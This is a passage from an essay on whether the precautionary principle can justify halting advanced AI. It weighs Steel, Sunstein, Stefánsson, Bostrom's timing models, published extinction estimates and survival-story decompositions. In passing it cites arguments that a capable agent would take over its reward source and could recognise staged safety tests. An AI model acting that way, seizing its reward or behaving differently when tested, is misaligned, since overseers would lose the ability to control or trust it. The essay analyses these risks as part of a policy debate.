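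A compromise doesn't help. If the legislature lets the company build the system slowly and under supervision, the critic can say the system might escape its supervisors, and the company can say the vaccine might arrive a year too late.

A defender of the unrestricted veto could answer that the rule applies only to development, so a catastrophe that follows from a halt doesn't count. That would make the rule consistent, but the defender would then need a reason to ignore the people who die in the pandemic. In *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle*, Steel rejects two reasons that philosophers have offered.

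Some philosophers say that the duty not to harm people is stronger than the duty to help them. This distinction, if it helps anyone, helps the company facing a ban, because a government that bans something is itself acting. If the ban leads to deaths, the government has broken the stronger duty, whereas protecting the public from the company falls under the weaker one.

Per Sandin suggests instead that a precaution is always taken against a particular danger. A doctor who gives a patient antibiotics before surgery is guarding against infection, and whether antibiotics will breed resistant bacteria is a separate question. Steel replies that people setting antibiotic policy have no good reason to ignore resistance.

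The defender might also point out that criminal courts favour one side, usually on the grounds that convicting an innocent person is worse than acquitting a guilty one. A legislature could similarly argue that wrongly building a system is worse than wrongly halting one, because it can lift a halt but can't reverse extinction. This argument is sensible in ordinary circumstances, but it doesn't help someone who counts every unrefuted story. The company can make its imaginary pandemic fatal to everyone, and then the harm from the halt is irreversible too.

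### Paralysis

In *The Paralyzing Principle*, the legal scholar Sunstein (2002) argues that a strong precautionary principle "forbids all courses of action, including inaction". He criticizes a milder version than Manson does, because he assumes, to avoid "palpable absurdity", that a risk must have minimal scientific plausibility before it counts. He still finds that the principle paralyzes, because both acting and not acting often carry plausible risks. Long trials protect patients from bad medicines but also keep good medicines from people who need them. A country that gives up nuclear power will probably burn more coal.

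Sunstein also discusses arsenic in American drinking water. In the worst case, leaving the old limit in place might lead to more than 100 deaths a year. A stricter limit would cost over $200 million a year and might save as few as six lives. The expense might itself cause deaths by making people poorer, since poorer people tend to be less healthy. Estimates range from one death for every $7 million of regulatory cost to one for every $50 million, so $200 million would mean between 4 and 29 deaths. Sunstein doesn't endorse any of these figures, and researchers dispute the effect. But a regulator who looks only at worst cases would have to reject both the old limit and the new one.

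According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Alan Randall replies that Sunstein assumes any risk at all triggers the principle and that acting and not acting are about equally risky. Most versions of the principle apply only to severe dangers. That restriction would rule out many of Sunstein's examples, but it doesn't distinguish between the two AI stories, since both end in mass death. Randall's point about unequal risks is more useful there, because one story may have much better evidence.

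### Steel's dilemma

Steel describes the objection as a dilemma. On a weak reading, the precautionary principle says only that people don't need certainty before they act, which critics call trivial because no reasonable person demands certainty. On a strong reading, it requires precautions against any scientifically plausible and serious hazard, and so often forbids the precautions too.

He thinks the weak reading is less trivial than it looks, because it rules out any decision method that leads to inaction whenever the science is uncertain. For example, cost-benefit analysis needs numerical probabilities, so the principle counts against relying on it when nobody has them. Regulators have also often failed to follow even the weak principle, delaying action because the proof was incomplete, as they did with asbestos.

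A common reply to the strong reading is to ignore any hazard that falls below a fixed standard of evidence. Steel says this isn't enough, because the contradiction returns as soon as the harm from the precaution meets the same standard. A rule that required "some evidence" would still forbid both options if there were some evidence for both AI stories.

Steel's solution is proportionality, which he divides into two tests. The first, consistency, requires that the version of the principle used to justify a precaution not also recommend against it. The second, efficiency, requires choosing the least costly precaution that passes the first test.

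The version that bans anything that could possibly cause a catastrophe also forbids banning the AI system, because the ban itself could possibly cause one. Every alternative to the ban fails the consistency test for the same reason, so this version can't justify anything. Under a version that requires some scientific evidence of catastrophe, a two-year halt passes the test if there is evidence that people could lose control of the system and none that the halt would leave them defenceless against a pandemic. The remaining question, efficiency, is whether a less disruptive measure, such as keeping the system in a sealed laboratory, would give the same protection.

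If both dangers meet the standard of evidence, the legislature can raise it until only one does. Steel recommends the least demanding standard that gives a consistent answer. But the standard can be set too high. Turner and Hartzell point out that a principle that demands too much evidence no longer applies where the science is uncertain, and those are the cases people wanted it for. If the evidence for the two dangers were equally strong, no standard would separate them, and the legislature would need another way to decide.

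### Stefánsson's impossibility results

Steel's tests remove one kind of contradiction, but a precautionary rule that allows some risk can still lead to others. In *On the Limits of the Precautionary Principle*, Stefánsson (2018) builds on work by Martin Peterson to prove two results about this.

Stefánsson begins by noting that most people accept some increase in the risk of catastrophe in return for a large enough ordinary benefit. AI research is one of his examples. Many scholars have warned that it could lead to catastrophe, but most people are happy for it to continue because it may bring benefits such as better medical diagnoses and fewer traffic deaths. A precautionary rule that allows such trades seems to need an exception, either for small differences in risk or for any risk below a threshold.

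Small differences in risk add up, which causes trouble for a rule that ignores them. Suppose a rule requires a regulator to choose the safer of two AI systems, whatever the benefits of the other, if their risks of catastrophe differ by at least one percentage point. A company releases ten successive upgrades, each of which adds 0.1 points of risk and enough medical benefit to make up for it. The regulator judges each version at least as good as the one before, so the tenth should be at least as good as the original. But the tenth is a full point riskier, so the rule ranks the original higher. The regulator's preferences are therefore circular, which most philosophers consider irrational.

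A threshold avoids the circle but has another problem. Suppose the rule allows up to 1% total risk, and two unrelated systems each carry a risk of 0.6%. The regulator would approve either system alone, because its benefits are large and its risk is under the threshold. Together they carry a risk of about 1.2%, so the regulator would have to refuse the pair. This breaks a condition that Stefánsson illustrates with a choice of cities. If you would rather live in Boston than in Miami in every season, you should prefer Boston for the whole year.

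A regulator could reply that it is right to refuse the pair because the total risk is what matters. Stefánsson grants that defenders of precaution might be willing to break this condition. In practice, though, a regulator that breaks it can't safely judge each system when a company applies for approval, and would have to consider together every system that anyone will ever propose.

The numbers in these examples are only illustrations. The proofs assume that people can judge one outcome more likely than another, even without putting a figure on either, and they don't apply where people are too ignorant to make that comparison. They also assume that the risk could in principle rise far enough to trigger the rule. Someone who wants to keep a precautionary rule can give up one of the other conditions, and Steel told Stefánsson that he interprets the results this way.

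Neither result applies to the unrestricted veto, because it allows no exceptions or trade-offs. It treats the slightest increase in the risk of catastrophe as outweighing any benefit. Stefánsson finds this position too implausible to deserve serious discussion. His results are a problem for more moderate views, and they show that adding an exception for small risks is harder than it sounds.

### When one side has better evidence

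An obvious answer to Manson is that some stories are more believable than others, and Rendall gives this answer for the climate. Cutting emissions or increasing them could conceivably ruin the planet, but increasing them is much more likely to. This is because scientists have a well-developed theory of how greenhouse gases cause warming and good evidence for it, but nothing comparable for the story in which emissions cuts lead to nuclear war.

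Rendall notes that this answer works only if the possible loss is finite. With an infinite reward like Pascal's, it doesn't matter which choice is more likely to bring it. The philosopher Alan Hájek imagines someone who ignores the wager and goes for a hamburger. This person may still end up believing in God someday, so eating the hamburger also has infinite expected value. Human extinction would be an enormous but finite loss, so it still matters which choice is more likely to cause it.

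People who want to halt AI development can make a similar argument. To support the danger of losing control, they can cite Cohen and colleagues, who explain why a capable agent would try to take over the source of its reward. The company's story requires that a pandemic arrive during the halt, that ordinary medicine and existing AI fail against it, and that the halted system would have succeeded. If each step had a one-in-ten chance, given the steps before it, the whole story would have a one-in-a-thousand chance. AI could also cause the pandemic by making it easier for people to produce biological weapons.

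The critic may well win this argument, but only by comparing the evidence on the two sides. After accepting that comparison, the critic can no longer say that a catastrophe counts merely because nobody has refuted it. Under the unrestricted veto, the company's one-in-a-thousand story would have been enough to forbid the halt, and so would a story with no evidence. The critic therefore can't consistently support both the halt and the veto.

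Comparing evidence ends the paralysis, but it doesn't solve the problem of Pascal's mugger. Rendall considers the possibility that television broadcasts will attract aliens, who might destroy the Earth or might save it from something else. If we have a vague hunch that they are slightly more likely to destroy it, should we stop broadcasting *The Simpsons*? Rendall thinks the question sounds absurd but doesn't dismiss it, because with stakes this high even a hunch could settle the matter. The philosopher Hans Jonas, whose case for precaution Rendall defends, wanted to give priority only to "well-grounded possibilities of disaster", not to "mere fearful fantasies".

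### The cost of delay

There is better evidence for some of the harms of a halt than for the imaginary pandemic. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, points out that about 170,000 people die every day, mostly from ageing and disease. An aligned superintelligence, one that shares human aims, might find ways to prevent most of these deaths. Bostrom therefore compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise kill the patient, and rejects the comparison to Russian roulette.

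His simplest model compares launching superintelligence immediately with never launching it. Without superintelligence, people alive today have an average of about 40 years left. He assumes that after a successful launch, medicine could keep everyone's risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If *x* is the chance that the launch kills everyone, launching increases life expectancy when (1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40, which is true for any *x* below about 97%.

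That figure depends heavily on the 1,400 years. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the average life, the highest acceptable risk would fall to 33%. The model also leaves out the option of launching later, which MIRI's researchers and the signatories of the Statement on Superintelligence would allow.

In Bostrom's later models, safety research makes a launch less risky each year, but people continue to die in the meantime. Someone with a life expectancy of 40 more years has about a 2.5% chance of dying in the next year. If a year of research would cut the risk of a launch from 20% to 10%, waiting raises this person's chance of being alive after the launch from 80% to about 88% (0.975 × 0.9). If research would cut the risk only from 2% to 1%, waiting lowers that chance from 98% to about 96.5%. The best delay in Bostrom's basic model is usually less than ten years, unless the initial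 risk is very high and research progresses slowly.

For many settings, Bostrom concludes that developers should build the system quickly and then pause for some months or a few years before deploying it. This depends on his assumption that safety research will go fastest once researchers can study the system itself. Cohen's point about agents that recognise staged tests is a reason to doubt that assumption, because the pause might produce reassuring results without making anyone much safer.

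Bostrom also lists ways a pause could do harm besides delaying the benefits. Work could move to military projects or to less careful countries. Governments could build an oppressive apparatus to enforce the pause. Chips and algorithms could keep improving in the meantime, so that AI advances dangerously fast when the pause ends. He gives no probabilities for these outcomes, so for now the list mainly shows what someone proposing a pause should investigate.

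*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* counts only the interests of people alive now. Discussing an online version of the paper, Bostrom wrote that he would not argue that this is "the correct stance", though he thought it could be part of a more plausible view. Including future generations could change the answer completely. Bostrom showed in 2003 that, if their interests count, even a very long delay can be worthwhile when it makes extinction less likely.

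In *Full speed ahead!*, Haggstrom objects to this omission and fears that policymakers will take the calculations literally. He also doubts that ordinary people would accept even a 1% chance of dying in an AI catastrophe for the prospect of living to 1,000. That is a guess about public opinion, but Bostrom's paper doesn't settle the matter either, because he calculates what would be good for people, not what they would agree to. Haggstrom thinks a solid majority of the world's population should consent before anyone builds superintelligence.

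A company or country that pauses alone may also lose its lead to a less careful rival. Two modelling papers from late 2026, *Agreements Have a Clock* and *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, examine how long such a pause could last. In the main scenario of *Agreements Have a Clock*, a rival overtakes the leader after 12 months. That number is largely an assumption, because the model sets the rival's speed so that the rival catches up in about a year.

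*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) treats a developer as promising both to keep the danger below a fixed ceiling at all times and to finish any pause before a rival catches up. In one scenario, researchers would need 35.5 months of learning to keep the danger under the ceiling, but the developer's lead allows only 12. The developer then has to break one of the promises or persuade the rival to pause as well. Miotti's case for an international treaty rests partly on the same problem.

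## Does concern about AI rest on tiny probabilities?

In Pascal's mugging, Pascal hands over his wallet because he multiplies a tiny probability by an enormous reward. The most common reply to people who compare AI risk with this case is that the probabilities in the AI debate aren't tiny. Ozy Brennan gives this reply in *AI risk is not a Pascal's wager*. Brennan asked people who work in AI safety how likely humanity is to go extinct in the next decade, and they gave answers such as 10%, 20% and 50%, or sometimes 99%. None of them put the chance at one in a sextillion and argued that the size of the future population made up for it.

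Brennan's own guess is about 1%, roughly the chance that someone has red hair or coeliac disease. People deal with chances of that size all the time. Engineers who work on malaria vaccines or sodium-ion batteries, by contrast, would be baffled if asked whether their work might kill everyone on the planet.

Brennan admits that some people reason like Pascal about the distant future, and calls them silly. If they take odds of one in a sextillion seriously, they would also have to consider whether human extinction might be good because it would let blissful and virtuous crabs evolve.

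Brennan's essay goes too far when it says people should rush ahead only with technologies that "we know for certain won't cause human extinction". Taken literally, this is the unrestricted veto again, since nobody can be certain about malaria vaccines either. Brennan probably means only that the risk from vaccines really is tiny, because the same essay calls it "truly Pascalian".

A reader who works in AI safety commented that the comparison with Pascal might still fit a person choosing a career, because one person can change the risk only by a tiny amount. Suppose 10,000 people together cut the risk of extinction by one percentage point. On average, each of them cuts it by one in a million, but with eight billion people alive, that is still 8,000 lives in expectation. A legislature deciding whether to allow a system has far more influence than any one of them, so the comparison is a weak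 objection to a law.

Chappell complains in *High-stakes uncertainty warrants caution and research* that philosophers who dismiss AI risk seldom make clear whether they think its probability is negligible or think people should ignore the risk even though it isn't. Anyone who compares AI risk with Pascal's mugging has to think the probability is negligible, which conflicts with most published estimates.

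### The published estimates

The most elaborate attempt to estimate the risk is a forecasting tournament that ran from June to October 2022, just before OpenAI released ChatGPT. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, it brought together experts on various threats to humanity and "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate short-term predictions. The participants spent months trying to persuade each other, and the organisers paid them for succeeding, but few changed their minds.

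The next year, 1,321 AI researchers answered a survey question about the probability of extinction or a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of humanity. Kauk (2026) reports in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* that the middle 90% of their answers ran from 0% to 70%. The mean was more than three times the median because some researchers gave very high numbers.

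In September 2026, Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, put the chance that AI "could kill all humans" at more than 10%. CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* reports that he spoke after a colleague resigned over similar concerns. The colleague, Jacob Coxon, had spent three years doing research at OpenAI and Anthropic. Tom's Hardware's *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'* quotes him accusing both companies of "gambling with our lives".

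| Who gave the estimate | When | Outcome | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI experts in the tournament | 2022 | Extinction from AI by 2100 | Median 3%, middle half 0.25% to 12% |
| Superforecasters in the tournament | 2022 | Extinction from AI by 2100 | Median 0.38%, top quarter 1% or more |
| AI researchers | 2023 | Extinction or severe disempowerment, no deadline | Median 5%, mean 16.2% |
| Evan Hubinger | 2026 | Death of all humans within ten years | More than 10% |

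Estimates from other well-known figures in AI also vary widely. *Here's how AI could kill us all* (Scribner, 2026) lists about 20% from Elon Musk, 10% to 25% from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and 99.99% from the safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy. Yann LeCun, another founder of modern AI, thinks doom is much less likely than a nuclear holocaust. Geoffrey Hinton says 10% to 20%, but told CNN that anyone who gives such a number is "really just making a wild guess".

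These numbers measure different things, though people often quote them as if they were the same, usually as "p(doom)". Scribner also reproduces results from a panel of 272 experts, who put the chance of a catastrophe from dangerous AI capabilities between 2025 and 2030 at 21.5%. That is far above the tournament's figures for the whole century, but the panel counted a loss of more than $100 billion as a catastrophe. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* asks whether AI will directly cause the deaths of more than 10% of humanity.

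Some estimates also come with conditions that people leave out when they repeat them. Maxwell (2026), in *Anthropic Researcher Says There’s 10% Chance of AI Killing ‘All Humans’*, reports that Hubinger considers the current risks low, and describes the 10% as the future risk without proper safeguards. A government that intends to require safeguards would also need to know the risk with those safeguards in place.

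Even so, the lowest median in the table, 0.38%, is 38 trillion times the probability that Pascal gives the mugger. But some informed people believe the risk is negligible. A quarter of the superforecasters gave estimates so low that they look like zero on a graph of the results.

### Why Narayanan and Kapoor reject the numbers

Narayanan and Kapoor know that the estimates are large, but object that forecasters have neither past cases nor a reliable theory to base them on. They consider the substitutes people have tried for past cases, such as animal extinctions, the industrial revolution, and accidents that killed many people. They think we can't learn from any of these whether anyone will build superintelligence or lose control of it, which are the main things a forecaster needs to know.

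*AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* argues that the written reasons the tournament's participants gave are the kind of speculation anyone might offer. One was that AI might cool the planet to make computers run faster and accidentally wipe out humanity. Another was that AI might look for resources in space and leave the Earth alone. People who take the danger seriously also concede that the numbers are subjective. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), a survey of AI dangers, notes that there is no standard method for calculating p(doom).

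Narayanan and Kapoor object to governments basing policy on such forecasts, but not to companies or private citizens using them. They argue that the government in a liberal democracy shouldn't restrict people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. A government that bans the open release of AI models owes an explanation to the companies that lose by the ban, and a forecaster's intuition is a weak explanation.

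Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a forecaster's good record shouldn't count without an explanation. They imagine two forecasters, F, who always reports the true probability, and G, who never goes below 1%.

The Brier score, a common way to mark forecasts, is the square of the difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A lower score is better. For an event whose true probability *p* is below 1%, G's score is worse than F's by (0.01 − *p*)² on average. If the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, only one event in a hundred is that unlikely, so the average gap over all events is 0.01³/3, or about 3 × 10⁻⁷.

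Luck affects the scores by much more than this gap. Narayanan and Kapoor estimate that a single score has a variance of about 0.1, so the average of *N* scores typically differs from its expected value by √(0.1/*N*). This deviation is as small as the gap only when *N* reaches about a trillion. The logarithmic score, which penalizes surprises more heavily, widens the gap to about 0.01²/4, or 2.5 × 10⁻⁵, but *N* must still exceed a hundred million for the deviation to be that small.

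These numbers hold only if F and G forecast different events. If they answered the same questions, most of the luck would cancel out, and roughly 100,000 forecasts would be enough to tell them apart under either score. If every question were also about an event with a true probability below 1%, about a thousand would be enough. A thousand such questions is a lot, but some forecasting sites could manage it.

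But they couldn't find a thousand questions about events that resemble human extinction, and skill at forecasting rare floods or bank failures might not carry over to forecasting extinction. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument about track records therefore depends mostly on the lack of comparable cases, and the problem with scoring is less serious than they suggest.

They also give reasons to think the estimates are too high. Many people become AI researchers because they believe AI will change the world, and then work among others who believe it too. Brennan similarly argues that people who look at the evidence and expect imminent extinction become safety researchers to try to prevent it, while people who expect AI merely to automate software engineering do something else.

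*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) reports a related finding by Field that experts disagree about the risk partly because some have been more exposed than others to the arguments for it. That could mean that the worried experts have absorbed their friends' views, or that the calm ones haven't read the arguments.

Scoring rules may push estimates up as well. A forecaster who gives zero probability to something that then happens gets an infinite penalty under the logarithmic score, so Narayanan and Kapoor think it is rational for an unsure forecaster to choose the high end of the range. But a high estimate needn't be biased, because someone who thinks the risk is equally likely to be one in ten or one in a thousand should report the average, about 5%.

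Their worry about copying has held up better. They predicted that once the tournament's medians were public, later forecasters might start from them, and estimates would converge without new evidence. Kauk's 2026 results look like an example. Kauk put the 2023 survey question to 241 language models and got a median of 10%, with the middle 90% of the models between 3.5% and 15.8%. Estimates from models released since March 2026 were closer together than those from older models.

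The models referred to polls, experts or forecasters in 18% of their explanations. Kauk concludes that the answers are probably not independent judgments and may simply reflect what people have already written. Adding the 241 models to the list of worried experts would count the same opinions twice.

### In defence of forecasting

Defenders of forecasting reply that people who refuse to give a probability usually have one in mind anyway. For example, Narayanan and Kapoor mention that Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself an optimist because her p(doom) was only 15%, and they comment that this is about a thousand times too high to count as optimism. So they would apparently expect an optimist to say about 0.015%. Without the numbers, all three might have called the risk "low" without noticing that they disagreed.

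Numbers also let people commit in advance to what would change their minds. Suppose a sceptic gives AI catastrophe a chance of one in 10,000, and a worried person gives it 10%. They agree that a national blackout caused by AI agents would be a bad sign. The sceptic gives the blackout a 1% chance and would raise the estimate of catastrophe to one in 1,000 if it happened. The worried person gives the blackout an 80% chance and would raise the estimate only to 10.2%. Because both gave their numbers in advance, everyone could see that a blackout had surprised the sceptic.

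Defenders also point to cases where forecasters did well on a question that looked unique. Forecasters on Metaculus raised their estimate of the chance that Russia would invade Ukraine from 34% in mid-December 2021 to 70% on 11 February 2022, about two weeks before the invasion, while some commentators were still publishing confident denials. Narayanan and Kapoor can answer that there have been many wars and troop build-ups. They accept geopolitical forecasting for that reason, and they also accept forecasts of AI milestones, where forecasters can establish a track record.

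The record on milestones undermines their suggestion that anyone who insists on using the tournament should trust the superforecasters over the AI experts. According to Longterm Wiki's *XPT (Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament)*, the superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which it achieved in July 2025. This is a single miss, and forecasting a mathematics competition is very different from forecasting extinction. But people who underestimate how fast AI will improve may also underestimate how soon it could become dangerous.

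A reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay pointed out that a single p(doom) mixes the danger from AI with a guess about how people will respond to it, so a legislature can't tell from the number how much a new law would help. Better forecasting wouldn't fix this. For an asteroid, a forecaster can estimate the chance of an impact if nobody acts, then work out how much a deflection mission would help. AI has no such baseline, because the danger comes from what people build, and companies already try to make their products controllable in order to sell them.

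### Survival stories

In *AI Survival Stories* (2026), Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne try to give the probability estimate some structure. They ask what would have to be true for humanity to survive, rather than how AI might destroy it, and consider four survival stories. They intend this to put the burden of proof on sceptics, who would have to say which survival story they believe instead of just calling a story of destruction speculative.

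| Survival story | What happens | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Technical plateau | Researchers never manage to build extremely powerful AI | AI is improving quickly and attracts a great deal of money and talent |
| Cultural plateau | Humanity bans the research | Each country and company gains by carrying on while others stop |
| Alignment | Powerful AI has goals that don't lead it to destroy people | AI and people may compete for resources, and people plan to control AI |
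| Oversight | People reliably detect and disable dangerous systems | Every safeguard can fail, and small risks add up over time |

They compare the four stories to four coins that humanity tosses in turn. If any coin lands heads, humanity survives, and if all four land tails, it doesn't. The coins may be biased, and each probability assumes that the earlier stories have already failed:

P(destruction) = P(no technical plateau) × P(no ban, given no technical plateau) × P(alignment fails, given neither plateau) × P(oversight fails, given that the other three have failed)

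Someone who gives each of the four stories a 50% chance gets a probability of 0.5⁴, or 6.25%, that all four fail. A pessimist who gives each story 10% gets 0.9⁴, or about 66%, and an optimist who gives each 90% gets 0.1⁴, or one in 10,000. With unequal chances of 10% for a technical plateau, 20% for a ban, 50% for alignment and 40% for oversight, the result is 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.6, or 21.6%.

Moderate differences of opinion about each story produce enormous differences in the total, which may partly explain why the published estimates are so scattered. Calling the risk tiny also requires great confidence in each story. To put the risk at one in a million, an optimist has to be about 97% sure of each story, even assuming that the ones before it have failed. To reach the 1 in 10 quadrillion that Pascal gives the mugger, the optimist has to be 99.99% sure of each.

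Cappelen and colleagues think the risk is at least 5%. If there is an 80% chance that one of the two plateaus saves humanity, extremely powerful AI still arrives in the other 20% of cases. To keep the total risk below 5%, alignment and oversight together must succeed more than 75% of the time in those cases. They call this a strong commitment for an optimist, but it is weaker than it sounds, because alignment and oversight with a 50% chance each already give 75% together.

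Their 5% is also hard to compare with the other estimates. They consider the next few thousand years, and they count near-extinction and a loss of human autonomy as destruction. If a risk of 6.25% were spread evenly over 3,000 years, it would come to about 0.2% per century, which is below even the superforecasters' median. (The risk probably wouldn't be spread evenly, and they say that their challenges could also apply to shorter periods.)

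### Missing stories

The philosopher Leonard Dung objects that the method overestimates the risk if the list leaves out a way to survive. For example, humanity might survive if many superhuman AI systems, none of them aligned with people, kept each other in check. One reason nobody has destroyed humanity is that no single person is powerful enough and it is hard to organise a large group to do it. The same might be true of AI systems.

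A longer list can greatly change the result. With eight stories instead of four, an optimist who is 82% sure of each can estimate the risk at one in a million. Dung points out that adding a final story called "anything else" doesn't solve the problem, because nobody can estimate the chance of scenarios they haven't thought of.

Kate Vredenburgh describes the assumption that causes this problem. People debating AI usually start by assuming that humanity will survive and ask what could destroy it, whereas people using this method start by assuming that powerful AI will destroy humanity and ask what could prevent that. The choice of starting point assigns the burden of proof for everything people don't know, so a possibility that nobody has listed counts towards destruction under this method but towards survival under the usual one.

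Dung proposes using both approaches. A list of survival stories gives an upper limit on the risk, and a list of ways that AI could destroy humanity gives a lower one. If the lower limit is above the upper one, at least one estimate is wrong. On this view, neither side's position is the default, and both have to argue for their numbers. The proposal is sensible, but the limits are only as reliable as the guesses behind them. Someone who badly overestimates the probability of one route to disaster can produce a "lower limit" far above the true risk.

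In their reply to critics, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne accept the world of many AI systems as a fifth survival story. They agree that their method gives an upper limit on the risk, but doubt that this limit is far too high. If you list the obvious reasons a friend might miss your party, such as illness or a cancelled babysitter, you will usually get a fair estimate of how likely the friend is to come, even though you haven't thought of everything.

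That works for parties because people have been to many and know why guests stay away. Nobody has experience of surviving superintelligence, so nobody knows how much the list leaves out. Narayanan and Kapoor complained about this lack of comparable cases.

In *What are the odds?*, Grossi (2025) shows how unstable the results are. His first point raises the estimated risk. Suppose half of the promising oversight methods use AI to watch other AI. Those methods won't work if people have failed to align AI, so the chance that oversight succeeds after alignment fails should be 25%, not 50%. This raises the total risk from 6.25% to about 9.4%. A similar adjustment for the overlap between oversight and a ban brings it to 10.4%.

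His second point can make the estimated risk much lower. If someone gives "other survival stories" a 50% chance, the risk falls from 6.25% to about 3.1%. If that category contains four separate stories with a 50% chance each, the risk falls to 0.4%. Ignorance alone gives no reason to prefer one of these answers, and Grossi suspects that nobody can justify a specific number or even a range.

He adds that trying to bring about one story can undermine another. If governments try and fail to ban AI research, the field may lose funding in the meantime, and people may then face a powerful system with outdated methods of control. A legislature that counts a ban among its protections would therefore have to count on oversight somewhat less.

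Other critics dispute how likely particular stories are. Rory Svarc defends alignment by pointing out that countries with conflicting goals seldom try to destroy one another. Cappelen and colleagues reply that countries deter each other because they are roughly comparable in power, and that people might not be able to deter a far more powerful AI. Aksel Sterri and Peder Skjelbred suggest that mass unemployment could lead to a ban. Cappelen and colleagues reply that the Luddites failed to stop textile machines, though New Jersey still bans drivers from pumping their own petrol.

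People can have these useful arguments without assigning numbers to anything. The reply also notes that the paper's overall estimates fit well with surveys of AI researchers. This agreement is weak support, since the paper was meant to give such estimates a better basis than opinion.

### Large numbers with little support

The "not tiny" reply answers the comparison with Pascal's mugger. On the superforecasters' estimate of 0.38%, the expected loss is about 30 million people now alive, which makes the risk important even without counting future generations. An objector can still say that the true probability is minute, but has to defend that claim against most of the people who have studied the question and explain which survival stories deserve such confidence.

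It doesn't explain where the 0.38% came from. That figure, like the 25% that both of Lohn's experts report, could rest on a great deal of evidence or almost none. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) finds that most work on catastrophic AI risk still handles uncertainty through narrative and varied scenarios, and rarely models probability explicitly. As a result, officials can't easily use that work to set risk thresholds or choose between policies.

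The farmer with the poisoned well would have the same trouble in court. If the plant's managers admitted that their warning about the valley was a guess, as Hinton admits his own estimate is, the farmer's lawyer would have to ask what the managers had seen in the plant that worried them.

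## How probable must a catastrophe be before it counts?

A legislature can keep far-fetched disasters out of its decisions by setting a plausibility threshold and ignoring whatever falls below it. Risk professionals already have such a rule, the de minimis principle, named after a legal maxim that courts shouldn't concern themselves with trifles. Carter and Peterson, in *On the Epistemology of the Precautionary Principle*, trace its use for risks to the US Food and Drug Administration in the 1980s. A great many substances can in principle cause cancer, and the agency argued that it could ignore those that were extremely unlikely to do so in the amounts people used. For certain food additives, the lifetime risk of cancer is 1 in 19 billion, so if everyone on Earth ate them, they would cause less than half a case on average.

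Bare possibilities support opposite actions equally well, as Manson's climate example shows, and this is a better reason to ignore such risks than saving effort. Campaigners against the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine point out that nobody can prove with absolute certainty that it never contributes to autism. But nobody can prove that about birthday parties either, and nobody can rule out that the vaccine prevents autism. A danger is worth acting on only if there is evidence that makes it more plausible than the possibilities that would justify doing the opposite.

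This requirement would exclude the scenario in which the weather model causes civilisation to collapse through a process nobody has imagined. It might not exclude a scenario with a little evidence behind it, such as television broadcasts attracting hostile aliens. To settle such cases, a legislature has to say how much evidence is enough, and the obvious way is to set a numerical threshold.

### A cut-off that falls as the stakes rise

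The simplest rule is a fixed cut-off. A regulator might ignore every event with a probability below one in a million, whether it would kill one person or everyone. Most people would want a lower cut-off for an event that would kill everyone, and a short calculation shows roughly how much lower.

Suppose a precaution costs C and removes a share r of the risk of a catastrophe, which would cause a loss of L. If the catastrophe has a probability p, the precaution prevents an expected loss of p × r × L. That is more than the precaution costs when

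p > C / (rL)

The break-even probability is the probability of catastrophe at which a precaution would be expected to save as many lives as it takes. Suppose a precaution causes a million deaths, perhaps by delaying new medicines, and halves the risk of a catastrophe that would kill all eight billion people. The break-even probability is 1,000,000 / (0.5 × 8,000,000,000), or 1 in 4,000. The result is sensitive to these inputs.

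| Cost of the precaution (C) | Share of risk removed (r) | Loss (L) | Break-even probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million lives | 0.5 | 8 billion lives | 1 in 4,000 |
| 1 million lives | 0.01 | 8 billion lives | 1 in 80 |
| 62 million lives | 0.5 | 8 billion lives | About 1 in 65 |
| 1 million lives | 0.5 | 10²⁰ lives | 1 in 50 trillion |

A ban in a country that does little AI research might remove only 1% of the risk, as in the second row. The 62 million in the third row is the number of people who die in a year at Bostrom's rate of 170,000 a day. A one-year delay would lose that many lives if superintelligence would have prevented all those deaths. In that case, the superforecasters' 0.38% is too low to justify the delay, but the AI experts' 3% is high enough. If the delay would lose a million lives, both estimates are high enough. Two people who agree about the danger can therefore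 disagree about a pause because they expect different benefits from the technology.

Counting future generations, as the last row does, makes the cut-off easy to manipulate. The break-even probability approaches zero as L grows, so a critic can push it below any positive probability by assuming a large enough future population. The formula is the expected-value calculation rearranged, so it is equally vulnerable to Pascal's mugging.

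A legislature can stop this by capping L. If it counts only the eight billion people now alive, a precaution that causes a million deaths is never worth taking for a risk below 1 in 8,000, even if it removes the whole risk. But this cap gives no weight to future generations, which many people would find hard to accept. The alternative is to keep the sliding cut-off but set a minimum probability, below which no scenario counts, however high its stakes.

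In *Pascal's Artificial Intelligence Wager*, Leben counts a catastrophe only if it meets a threshold of plausibility, and treats the loss as "perhaps infinite". In 2008 the chemist Otto Rössler tried to stop physicists from switching on the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, in case it made a black hole that destroyed the Earth. Leben suggests that Rössler's worry may fall below the threshold, while the danger from AI is above it. Above the threshold, an infinite loss outweighs any finite benefit, which seems to rule out building AI. But Leben also finds it plausible that humanity might die out because it lacked AI to protect it from some other threat. Leben concludes that the two infinite losses cancel out, and favours building AI for its ordinary benefits.

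If losses are infinite, a scenario's weight depends entirely on whether it passes a probability threshold, which Leben never specifies. A scenario slightly below the threshold counts for nothing, while one slightly above it outweighs the end of poverty and disease. Letting the infinite losses cancel out is no more believable. That would treat a 20% chance of extinction with AI and a 0.1% chance without it as equal, though no patient would consider two operations with those risks of death equally dangerous.

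### How many scenarios can pass a fixed floor?

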